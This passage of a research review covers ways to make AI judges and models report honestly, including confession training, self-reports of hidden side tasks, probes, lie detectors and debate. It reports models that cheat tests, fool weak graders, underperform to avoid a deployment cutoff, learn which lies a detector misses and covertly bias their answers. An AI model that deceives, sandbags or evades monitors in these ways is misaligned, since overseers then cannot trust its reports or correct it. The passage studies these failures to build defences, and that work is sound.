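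A second judge from another family would not share all of these errors. Wang tested Llama 3.2 3B on wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Those that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter judge had little effect, with f at 0.05 for one optimizer and −0.18 for the other. Those that had fooled the 3- and 7-billion-parameter judges worked better, with f between 0.07 and 0.36, although some from the 7-billion-parameter judge were right answers that the automatic marking had misread. Errors that fool a stronger judge may also be more likely to fool other judges. If so, a second judge would help least where the first is already good.

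## Can a judge be trained or checked so that it reports what it recognises?

A larger judge, or a second judge from another model family, may recognise more flaws, but neither gives the first judge an incentive to report the flaws it already recognises. Bottman and Oblomkov created that incentive by giving a large reward for verdicts that a checker had confirmed and later reducing it, but no such checker exists for essays or medical advice. Other researchers have looked for ways to get honest reports without a checker, and have mostly tested them on models that report on their own work.

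### A second answer that earns a reward only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model's main answer, a system message asks for a second output, the confession. The confession lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and is also rewarded for the admission.

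The model could also lie in the confession, and the grader could believe it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that lying would usually get less reward. In its example, an honest attempt at a hard programming task passes the tests 10% of the time and a program that cheats passes 50% of the time, so cheating is the better policy for the main answer. A denial might also fool the confession grader half the time, but an admission can point to the line that cheats. If the grader accepts that evidence more than half the time, admitting the cheating gets more reward. Admitting can therefore be the better policy even with a quite unreliable grader, provided that it accepts true admissions more often than false denials. This is the same comparison as the threshold in the bluffing experiments, with the chance that the grader accepts a true admission in place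 of pr and the chance that it accepts a false denial in place of b.

OpenAI's researchers tested this by having a weaker model grade both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a length for each sentence. One asked for a letter from a chef with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model being trained learned to make its answers look compliant when they were not. During training, the grader's verdicts on the answers became less accurate, but the confessions became more accurate even though the same weak model graded them. By the end, the trained model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had not complied.

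On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it is not the reporting gap. In 100 cases, 4.4 unconfessed ones would be 5.5% of the misbehaviour if the model misbehaved in 80, but 22% if it misbehaved in only 20. Comparing this figure with another method's therefore requires knowing how often the model misbehaved.

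OpenAI reports that most of the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. If so, h was high and most of the remaining failures were failures of recognition, which a reward for honesty can't fix. Claude Opus 4.8 passed interval-merging programs, apparently because it misunderstood the task, so it would have had nothing to confess. OpenAI's explanation depends on how well its researchers could tell confusion from concealment, and a model that convincingly pretended to be confused would look much the same as one that was.

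Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved round of training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, it became more likely to name the instruction it had broken, whereas before it had often said it wasn't sure whether it had done anything wrong. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model learned that a score above 50% would stop its deployment. In most of the missed cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit.

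A confession also covers only the questions on the form, so a model could answer them all honestly without mentioning a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, isn't limited to those questions and may contain the problem. In a first comparison, Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring model either the confession or the chain of thought and asked it to detect influences such as a hint or a bias. The monitor often did worse with confessions, although they helped in some cases. Judges also failed to mention such influences in the experiments with made-up labels on answers, so confessions may be a weak remedy for biases that a judge can't detect.

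One practical advantage of the method is that the grader doesn't need to know the right answer. A developer could add confessions to ordinary training tasks as well as to special tests of honesty. OpenAI has tried this only on a small scale.

### Teaching the admission itself

In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained models to call a tool named report_scheming() whenever they secretly worked against their user, rather than trying to make them honest in general. The researchers had agents pursue a hidden side task while doing the user's main task, in 45 simulated environments. A labeller who could see the full instructions then inserted a call to the tool beside each step that served the hidden task. After filtering, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about 400 pairs of examples.

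In 15 new environments, the share of runs ending in a successful, undetected attack fell from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1, from 33% to 14% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 41% to 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. After training, the agents were still willing to carry out the hidden task. If GPT-4.1 succeeded as often as before, the tool exposed about nine in ten of its successful attacks. The model almost never called the tool during innocent work.

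Training GPT-4.1 to ignore hidden malicious instructions, a more direct remedy, also cut the share of harmless system instructions it followed from 97% to 4%. Self-report training avoided this side effect because it added a signal without changing the model's other behaviour. It also carried over to cases where nobody had told the agent to misbehave, such as a simulated company where the agent discovers that an executive plans to replace it.

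The researchers also had another model rewrite the agents' instructions to get past each defence. The agents self-reported less often when the new instructions presented the hidden task as legitimate. An outside monitor had different weaknesses, and the two defences together resisted these attacks better than either did alone.

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can switch on or off, for honest reporting. The adapter stays off while the model answers. The developer then switches it on and adds a short text asking for a review, and the model writes an assessment of its own answer ending in "pass" or "fail". Since the adapter is off during normal use, training it can't change the model's ordinary answers.

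The training examples need labels, and if an outside reviewer chose them from the text of the answers alone, the adapter could become a human simulator. Dietz and colleagues therefore gave their reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, extra information. For each task, Claude wrote one neutral system prompt and one that encouraged a fault such as flattering the user, and it knew which prompt had produced which answer when it reviewed them. The adapter could still learn to simulate a reviewer who has seen both prompts, so the best test uses information that this reviewer never had.

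The main test uses a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in a reward model, such as a preference for answers that mention the populations of countries, and to deny doing so. The adapter's training examples contained none of these biases.

| Reviewer of the trained model's answers | Answers exploiting a bias that it flagged | Clean answers that it passed |
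|---|---|---|
| The trained model, adapter off | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The trained model, adapter on | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The written reviews sometimes named the particular bias, which a reviewer couldn't have guessed from the answer. With the adapter on and no answer to review, the model often reported having such biases and listed some of them. This is good evidence that the adapter draws on information stored in the model.

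In many cases the adapter's review described the exploit accurately, argued that it was acceptable in this instance, and ended in "pass", so a developer who read only the final flag would have missed the exploit. The method also did badly at catching invented statistics unless the researchers trained it on them specifically. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may make up a number without representing it as false, in which case the adapter has no recognition to report.

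On a smaller model, Qwen3 14B, the adapter beat a probe on kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training, with 90.6% accuracy against 81.0%. But the researchers trained each 70-billion-parameter version only once, and most of their figures come from one artificially corrupted model. The most accurate version keeps the adapter on while the model rereads its answer, which slightly changes the activations. A version that left them unchanged reached only 85% to 87% accuracy overall. An automated attacker that targeted the adapter directly got a harmful answer past it after about four attempts on average, though a small change to the review text stopped the attacks on one of two models.

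*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a method that reduces another kind of error, false admissions. An earlier method trained one adapter on a collection of models with known hidden behaviours and then applied it to new models. The new method trains a separate adapter for each model on that model's own fine-tuning data, which roughly halves the rate of false admissions. It requires access to that data, which a developer auditing its own judge would normally have.

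### Whose work is the report about?

In all these experiments a model reports on its own behaviour, whereas a judge usually evaluates another model's output. Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model has access to all the internal reasoning behind its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. They ask whether confessions would be as accurate about another model's answers, but leave the question for later work.

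In the table above, ordinary Llama 3.3 70B caught 46.1% of the exploits as an outside reviewer, while the corrupted copy caught 96.6% of its own. The ordinary model didn't write the answers, had never learned the invented biases and had no adapter, so we can't tell which of these differences caused the gap. A fairer test would put the adapter on the ordinary model and have it review the same answers.

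Lee and colleagues' results are more informative because they gave an outside monitor the same training data as the agents. The monitor, GPT-4.1, was as capable as the strongest agent. With its threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that the agents themselves reported, and training on the same examples didn't close the gap. It did worst when no single action looked suspicious, such as when an agent preferred an expensive flight that appeared normal. On attacks that were visible in individual actions, it did at least as well as the self-reports.

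This suggests that training a model to report is easier when it already has the information. An outside judge of the flight booking has to recognise the problem first, and rewarding honesty does not supply the missing knowledge. If the judge does recognise a flaw, as it might in the binary search, the confession methods could still help. The judge's own action is its verdict, so a developer could ask it to confess whether the verdict followed its instructions, including the instruction to reject broken programs. The judge could then report, "I called this correct although the sum can overflow." None of these teams reports testing this.

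A judge that can report what it recognises may not do so without being asked. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) separates willingness to report from ability. The researchers give models tools that open and close channels to AI and human monitors, and each open channel carries a structured report of any misbehaviour. They also caution that models remain unreliable at reporting their internal states. A refusal to use a channel is therefore easier to interpret than a false report, which could come from unwillingness or inability.

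### Lie detectors that decide what gets a second look

Developers can read a model's activations instead of relying on what it reports. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) uses a probe as a lie detector during training. Its dataset has about 65,000 questions, each with one truthful response and one that contradicts the context. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks the app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened. One response discloses the incident and the other denies it.

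The researchers train the detector on 5% of the examples, for which they know which response is the lie. They then simulate two kinds of labeller for the rest. A cheap labeller prefers the lie, and an expensive one recognises it and prefers the truth, but the expensive one sees only the responses that the detector flags. An unflagged lie gets a reward of 2, the truth 1 and a flagged lie −1. The chance that the truthful response wins a comparison is

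P(truth preferred) = exp(R_truth) / (exp(R_truth) + exp(R_lie))

which makes the lie the winner about 73% of the time if it is unflagged and 12% if it is flagged. A reward model learns from these preferences, and the chatbot trains against the reward model. The detector has no other influence on training.

A lie still earns more than the truth whenever the detector misses it. If the detector flags a share t of lies, a lie chosen without regard to the detector earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average, which is less than the reward for the truth once t is above one third. In the experiments, however, a model with 8 billion parameters trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of its responses when the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies, and the detector missed nearly all of the lies the model told. The model probably learned during training which lies the detector misses, much as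 a judge can learn which bugs its labellers miss.

How often the trained model lied depended partly on the detector's accuracy and the training algorithm, both of which a developer controls. A model trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies lied in 8% of its responses to a sample of prompts, while one trained with a detector that caught 57% lied in 93%. DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of responses, kept the rate of lying below 25% with realistic detectors. GRPO scores the model's own attempts, so the model can learn which lies get past the detector.

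The researchers also varied the penalty for drifting from the model's starting point. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought the share of lies towards zero. With a weak penalty, about 90% of responses were undetected lies. Developers had already trained these Llama models to be honest, so the penalty helped keep them honest. The penalty would do much less for a judge that started out approving flawed answers.

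Many of the lies that evaded the detector still scored higher than truthful responses, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms. The researchers computed these scores from the original model's activations, so the trained model could evade the detector only by changing what it wrote. Its own activations may have contained a clearer signal.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the procedure on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of responses for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. The trend was reliable only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies.

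Greater capability had two opposing effects. With weaker detectors, larger reward models were better at learning the cheap labellers' preference for undetected lies, a drawback of greater capability when the training labels are wrong. But larger chatbots also lied less before training, and the penalty for drifting kept them close to that initial behaviour. The second effect was larger, so the improvement with capability depended on the chatbots' initial behaviour and the penalty rather than on the reward model.

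The detector also needs the right kind of training examples. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it on prompts from the MASK benchmark, undetected lies were still rare, but for Qwen models it flagged more than 30% of truthful responses when set to catch 90% of lies. A detector trained on other models' responses did badly on the 8-billion-parameter model's own responses, flagging more than half of the truthful ones at strict settings.

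In a cheaper version, the developer rejects every flagged response and doesn't use the expensive labeller. Undetected lies stayed at about the same level, roughly 10% to 20% with good detectors, even when the detector flagged many truthful responses. This is surprising, since the training then penalises truthful answers too. The researchers didn't measure the effect on the models' wider abilities, which this version may have harmed. Their experiments also covered only lies that the context contradicts. A code judge that overlooks an overflow doesn't contradict anything in its instructions, and a detector for that failure would need examples of code whose flaws somebody already knows.

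### Reading the judge and then training on the reading

A developer could also ignore a judge's verdict and use a probe's reading of its activations, following a procedure published by Mukherjee and Sitaram. This avoids losing any information at the output stage, though their probes gained little on benchmarks where surface features gave no clue to the better answer. The reading is safest when it isn't used in training. If it is used to reward another model, that model's outputs can exploit the probe's mistakes, as the chatbots did with the lie detector. If it is used to train the judge itself, the judge's activations can shift so that the probe no longer reads them correctly.

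*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests the second case on chatbots. A probe scores the model's activations as it writes, and training penalises each token (a word or piece of a word) by max(0, 1 + z), where z is the probe's score and is positive when the probe detects dishonesty or harm. The penalty is zero when z is −1 or lower. Another term keeps the model's other answers close to the original model's. When the probe stayed fixed, the model's activations shifted until the probe scored them as safe and the harmfulness penalty fell to zero, but its answers to harmful requests still scored above 0.40 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1.

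The alternative is to update the probe after every change to the model, using the same labelled examples. Training Qwen3 14B this way raised its honesty score on 100 MASK prompts from 47% to 63% with a single linear probe, and to 75% with a set of linear probes that all had to be satisfied. When asked for an article "proving" that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the original model wrote one, while the trained model objected that the claim was false. The researchers looked for signs that the trained model had stopped giving coherent answers and found none. They chose which version of each model to keep partly by its MASK score, so the reported gains are probably a little too high.

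They then fitted new probes to the trained models from scratch, and these separated honest from dishonest responses with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as before training. Some researchers hold that developers should never train on what they read from a model's internals, because that could destroy the means of checking it. This result shows that the damage isn't inevitable. However, the test used new examples of the same kind as those used to train the probes, and training ran only long enough to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers who ran the test leave open what stronger optimisation would do.

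Training on a probe also doesn't show a model what a good answer looks like. In the experiments on harmfulness, models rarely refused a dangerous request openly and more often treated it as innocent or produced broken text. A judge trained this way on a probe for unreported flaws might start flagging them, or it might stop representing them as flaws. A developer would need to test the judge on programs with known bugs to find out which had happened.

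### Paying a critic to object

Debate moves the job of reporting from the judge to a critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one model to play two roles on hard mathematics problems. The generator writes a solution, and the critic writes an objection to it. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stay fixed. It reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the generator, the generator receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

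Without the critic, the generator learned to exploit the judge, as usual. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, and its solutions relied increasingly on persuading the judge. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the generator kept its best performance. The generator's peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded right answers directly. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the ordinary judge and a perfect checker, but this was a gain of only two percentage points. The stability probably matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

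The critic's reward depends only on the judge's votes. In one version, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws. But it earned nothing for agreeing, and training made it as adversarial as a critic told to argue against every solution. Some of its objections identified steps the generator had skipped, and others quibbled over the wording of the problem. Such a critic reports nearly every flaw it recognises, but it also objects to many sound answers, so the judge has to work out which objections point to real flaws.

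The critic could also win by exploiting the judge. In early runs the judge favoured longer objections, so the critic made its own longer and longer and soon won almost every debate. Limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words fixed this, though a subtle error may take more words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that a debate without such limits will normally end with the critic exploiting the judge. They contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and others, in which the generator's accuracy also rose but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

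When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and restricting it to very short responses, the critic often made false claims and the judge accepted them. The verdicts were more accurate when the generator could reply to the objection, and the weakened judge then came close to the results of the standard judge without a reply.

In a further experiment, the researchers kept the generator fixed and used true labels to reward the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong, but it improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the right verdict. Its accurate classification is the clearest evidence here that training can make a model report accurately on solutions it didn't write in that conversation, although the training required the answer key that the other remedies are meant to replace. The slow improvement at convincing the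 judge suggests that the judge was the obstacle, perhaps because its votes were noisy or hard to change.

### When an objection helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested which judges benefit from a critic without any training. A stronger model writes and defends an answer, the same model also acts as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the answer, and a weaker model judges. In the comparison condition, the judge sees the same defence but no critic. They measured the gain in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones.

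| Task | Stronger model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120b (68%) | gpt-oss-20b (59%) | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |

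The gap in solving ability between critic and judge is almost the same in the first and fourth pairs, yet the critic helped only in the first. Elasky and colleagues found that two other conditions matched the results. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims for itself. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked much less often once the critic joined, treating its objection as one more opinion to summarise. Because both conditions failed together in those pairs, the five pairs can't show whether either would be enough alone.

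Where the critic helped, the rate at which judges passed wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while wrong rejections hardly changed. Further rounds of argument after the first objection added nothing measurable. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge did benefit from a reply, but that was during training, while the generator and the critic were both learning to persuade it. Before relying on a critic, a developer could test both conditions by comparing the critic's accuracy with the judge's on problems with known answers, then reading the judge's responses to see whether it checks objections or repeats them.

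Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) raise a further objection in *Confirmation bias*. Many earlier tests of debate used a model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. In practice, an evaluator knows that the model is usually right and may see its answer first, which encourages deference. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people judge hard questions with help from a GPT-4 model that was right on 75% of them, and told the participants that it was right most of the time. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This helped when the model was wrong but gave no advantage overall.

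In a second study, participants read the model's long answers and looked for evidence online, and one group also had research guidance from the model. Both groups grew more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either people alone or the model alone. On factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer were less often right. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That method works less well as models come to know everything the evaluator does.

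Always agreeing with the model is a demanding baseline for a judge to beat, because if the model is right 75% of the time, the judge scores 75% without catching any flaws. Suppose an objection leads the judge to reject a share x of the wrong answers and a share y of the right ones. Its accuracy is then 0.75(1 − y) + 0.25x, which exceeds 75% only if x is more than three times y. For a model that is right 95% of the time, x must be more than 19 times y. AI judges may not defer as people do, but those that Elasky and colleagues tested agreed with the stronger model too readily when nobody objected. A developer might still accept a judge that falls short of this baseline if its verdicts serve as rewards, because a wrong pass reinforces the flaw, while a wrong rejection withholds a reward from a good answer.

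## What changes when the judge is asked about values rather than facts?

Most experiments on AI judges have a way to check the verdict, such as a hidden test or an answer key, but developers also want verdicts on many questions that have no right answer. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to move his father into a care home against the father's wishes. One reply assures him that he is doing the right thing. The other describes what his father stands to lose and asks what the family has tried at home. A judge must choose the better reply, and there is no test or answer key to check its choice.

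### What people would approve of on reflection

If the developer asks raters which reply they like, they may choose one because they enjoy reassurance or overlook what the first reply omits, and a chatbot trained on their choices will learn to reassure. One proposed replacement is idealized approval, which is what people would approve of if they were fully informed and had reflected. It keeps human values as the standard, removes mistakes caused by ignorance or haste, and allows for people changing their minds.

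Christiano and colleagues sketch a way to judge the actions an AI system chooses between. They argue that asking the system how good the consequences would be doesn't work, because the answer may need concepts that people don't have yet, for instance to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally. Their proposal asks a person only for a local judgment about the next 24 hours. The person considers possible people who could take over the decision, usually versions of themselves tomorrow, and picks the one they trust most. They would normally prefer a version who has eaten to one who missed a meal. The AI system then predicts whom that delegate would pick, and repeats this through a long chain of delegates. The last delegate's opinion of the action decides.

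Small errors at each link could lead the chain somewhere bad. Christiano and colleagues answer that people already run this risk, because their choices today shape who they will be tomorrow. They don't expect an AI system to predict in detail what people in the distant future will think. It would only need to keep people safe and gather resources for them to use once they had worked out what they want, and it can tell that they would object to being powerless.

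That answer doesn't help a judge of chatbot replies, because the verdict on the care home depends on the details of what reflective people would think, and Christiano and colleagues don't expect the system to predict those details.

### No certificate for a value

In the bluffing experiments, the reward for "buggy" depended on a checker that ran the counterexample. No checker can confirm that reflective people would dislike the reassuring reply, so a rater has to decide whether to reward an objection. In the condition pr/b > 1, p is now the chance that a rater accepts the objection. With r = 1 and b = 0.5, objecting has the higher expected reward only if raters accept the objection more than half the time. A judge that predicts a considered verdict most raters would reject gets more reward by leaving it out, so the reward again favours a human simulator.

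A developer may still be able to check parts of the verdict. If the reassuring reply cites a law that doesn't exist or gives the wrong fees, the developer can confirm the mistake and reward the judge for finding it. That doesn't settle how much the father's wishes should count.

### Three things the judge might report

A verdict of "the second reply is better" could be any of three reports.

| What the judge reports | In the care home example | What could show it is wrong |
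|---|---|---|
| What present raters would approve of | Most raters will choose the reassuring reply | Asking the raters |
| What it predicts reflective people would approve of | People who knew the father and thought it over would choose the other | Informing some raters and giving them time, which tests it only in part |
| What it prefers itself | It chooses the second reply when nobody else's opinion is at stake | Its choices in other conversations |

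A judge can withhold a belief only if it holds one, so a developer could apply the MASK benchmark's test for a belief to each row. If the judge consistently predicts in neutral conversations that reflective people would choose the second reply, but passes the first when its verdict sets a reward, it has a reporting gap, even though nobody can check the prediction.

Current raters' preferences are a matter of fact, which a judge can predict well or badly. The judge may also have little information that its verdicts leave out. On one dataset of people's preferences between replies, the probe used by Mukherjee and Sitaram did no better than the judge's verdicts.

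Predictions about a particular person are less stable. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested numerical predictions such as how much a person would pay for an item. If a model predicts that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also predict that they would pay $10 to swap the second for the first. The models' predictions were not consistent in this way, and no single utility function (a scale that assigns each option one value) could faithfully summarise them. If a judge's predictions about reflective approval also change with the wording, it has no settled prediction to conceal.

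Well-informed people can go on disagreeing, so even a perfect predictor might find no single answer. The honest verdict is then that they would split. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current frontier models systematically fail to tell when stated preferences settle a question and when they don't. It warns that a model creates an artificial consensus when it confidently combines preferences that don't settle the question. A judge with this weakness would make a confident choice in the care home case without withholding anything.

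Researchers also disagree about whether models have stable preferences of their own. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers fitted a ranking to each of seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes in four areas, including policy and religion. The rankings predicted choices left out of the fitting with 94.4% accuracy on average. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that models' choices are intransitive in ways no single ranking can explain, and that a mixture of several rankings often predicts new choices better.

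A mixture of rankings can produce a cycle even if each ranking is coherent. Suppose a model uses each of three rankings a third of the time: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each in two runs out of three. The model has a favourite option in each run but no overall favourite. The two findings can both be true, because one ranking may predict most choices correctly while a mixture explains the rest. For a judge, the practical test is to repeat the neutral question many times before claiming that a verdict hides a preference.

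### Agreeing with a fact and agreeing with an opinion

Sycophancy also means something different when a question has no correct answer. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, define factual sycophancy as a shift from correcting a user's false claim to accepting it, and opinion sycophancy as a shift from a neutral position to endorsing the user's opinion as the model's own. The second definition doesn't require the new position to be wrong.

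Researchers tested whether a model represents sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions in the same way. In each conversation, a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant corrects the claim or stays neutral on the opinion, and the user pushes back with one of ten stock phrases. The model under study then writes the next reply. The phrases contain no new argument, so a model that gives in isn't responding to better reasons. For each model and type of sycophancy, the researchers kept 500 conversations where the model gave in and 500 where it held firm. They trained a probe on activations from the end of conversations of one type and tested it on both types.

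| Model | Training conversations | AUROC on facts | AUROC on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, a probe trained on either factual or opinion sycophancy works nearly as well on the other kind. In Llama, a probe trained on factual sycophancy does little better than guessing on opinion sycophancy. The steering directions that raise or lower the two kinds were similar in Gemma (cosine similarity 0.84, where 1 means the same direction) but almost unrelated in Llama (−0.11). Steering Llama with the two directions separately reduced opinion sycophancy to as little as 7% while keeping the replies usable, compared with 14% for one combined direction.

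Depending on the model, a probe trained on judges that accept false claims could therefore miss a judge that adopts a user's moral opinion. The result covers only two fairly small models, and Baez and colleagues acknowledge that differences between their datasets may explain part of it. The probes also read the activations after the model had written its reply, so they may detect agreement in the text, and they don't show that the model gave up a view of its own.

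### When the judge's own values move the answer

A judge may also answer from its own preferences when the developer asked for someone else's. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) defines value leakage as a model's values influencing its answer against the user's stated or implied wishes. It calls the leak covert if a user who took the model's statements at face value would believe the answer was unbiased.

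Their clearest experiment asks for estimates that nobody can easily check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user asks for the most accurate figure and mentions a bet: an estimate above a threshold sends money to a good cause and one below it to a bad cause, or the reverse. The threshold is the model's own median answer without the bet, so an unaffected model should land on the good side half the time. The researchers define

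bias = 2 × (share of answers on the good side − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, meaning that about 90% of their estimates sent money to the good cause. GPT-5.6 had a bias of 0.16, with 58% of its estimates sending money to the good cause.

A single answer is not enough to tell whether the bet influenced it, so Betley and colleagues calculated how many answers must have been biased to produce the overall shift. They then attributed these to runs in the way most favourable to the model, starting with runs in which its written reasoning openly admitted the bias. Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often admitted aiming for the good side. For Claude models, many of the biased answers could only have come from runs in which the model claimed to ignore the bet. In one run, the upper limit for the good cause to benefit was 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started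 at 54 million, revised this to 48 million, which it called its honest answer, and then went down to 36 million. Betley and colleagues conclude that such a model is either unaware of what it is doing or aware and dishonest.

The bet tells the model which outcome the user presumably wants, so part of the effect may be sycophancy. In a variant where the estimate decided only whether the user or a friend picked the charity, Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly. The bias was also at or near its highest when the only consequence was that the user and the friend had to run 200 metres naked. The term "values" therefore only loosely describes what changes the answer in this test.

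Another experiment used the coding agents Claude Code (from Anthropic) and Codex (from OpenAI) as judges, asking them to pick the best of four answers to each question in a file. One model had written all the answers, and the researchers labelled them at random with the names of four models, so a fair judge would pick each name 25% of the time. Both agents favoured the names of more capable models. On a set of mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and those labelled GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in 26%. Codex favoured GPT-4o on a set of general instructions but not on the proofs. A model then checked what the agents wrote for the user in 250 runs per agent on each set. It found no mention of a possible bias or of using the names to choose an answer.

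An instruction to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. An instruction to load only the questions and answers removed the bias in both. When a developer knows which information is irrelevant, hiding it is better than asking the judge to disregard it.

When a judge is asked about values, its answer may be skewed even if no data is hidden. Betley and colleagues asked models to score 100 leisure activities and, in separate conversations, to pick at random between two of them for a group of friends. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's score and how often the model picked it was 0.82. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model could read a clock as a source of randomness, because the model often decided what the reading meant after seeing it. With a coin flip, which has an obvious rule, the correlation was 0.14. The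 scores also correlated with what the model thought was good for the user, so the researchers can't rule out that it was trying to help.

Comparing answers to prompts that differ in one irrelevant detail reveals a bias without an answer key, so the method is useful for verdicts about values. However, it reveals the bias only on average, so a reward for a single verdict can't penalise it. Betley and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may struggle to remove the bias for this reason. They also note that models differ a lot, so some training methods may reduce it.

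### Accuracy on inputs chosen to fool the judge

Some alignment researchers argue that even if a judge reported its best prediction of what people would approve of on reflection, that prediction would be a poor thing to optimize. If one part of a system proposes plans and aims only at a high grade from another part, it is searching for plans that the grader overrates. The grader must then be accurate on every plan the search can reach, including those that exist only because they fool it. A grader for planting flowers would have the same weakness, so the problem doesn't come from the complexity of human values. Idealized approval doesn't avoid the problem either, because the system optimizes a prediction of that approval. Some input might also mislead real people, even if they had thousands of years to deliberate.

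The danger grows with the number of replies searched. Suppose that one reply in a million gets full marks it doesn't deserve. A search through ten replies has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one. A search through three million finds one about 95% of the time, and picks it because nothing scores higher.

Researchers who make this argument prefer a system that values the outcome itself. It would choose plans using its own judgment and have no reason to look for ways to trick that judgment, since a trick would bring it less of what it values. The approach could still work if the system's values were imperfect, much as two students can both care about school for slightly different reasons.

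Critics reply that the grader needs to be accurate only on inputs that the optimizer can find, which is a lower standard than perfection. They add that developers must also train values into the system the other side prefers, and a mistaken reward can instil the wrong ones. For example, a developer who rewards convincing pictures of diamonds may get a system that values pictures. Critics also argue that the grader could see more than the finished plan, including the reasoning behind it, and could become more capable along with the optimizer. The other side answers this last point by arguing that judging isn't easier than proposing when the proposer knows how the judge works and aims at its weaknesses.

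Both sides accept that human judgment has to enter somewhere, but they disagree about whether a system should pursue that judgment or the thing being judged. For AI judges in training, what they agree on matters more, because selecting for high verdicts can produce exploitation whether or not the system being trained aims at a high grade. Training an agent to value good outcomes would have the same problem if a judge supplied the reward.

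### Flagging an attempt to sway the verdict

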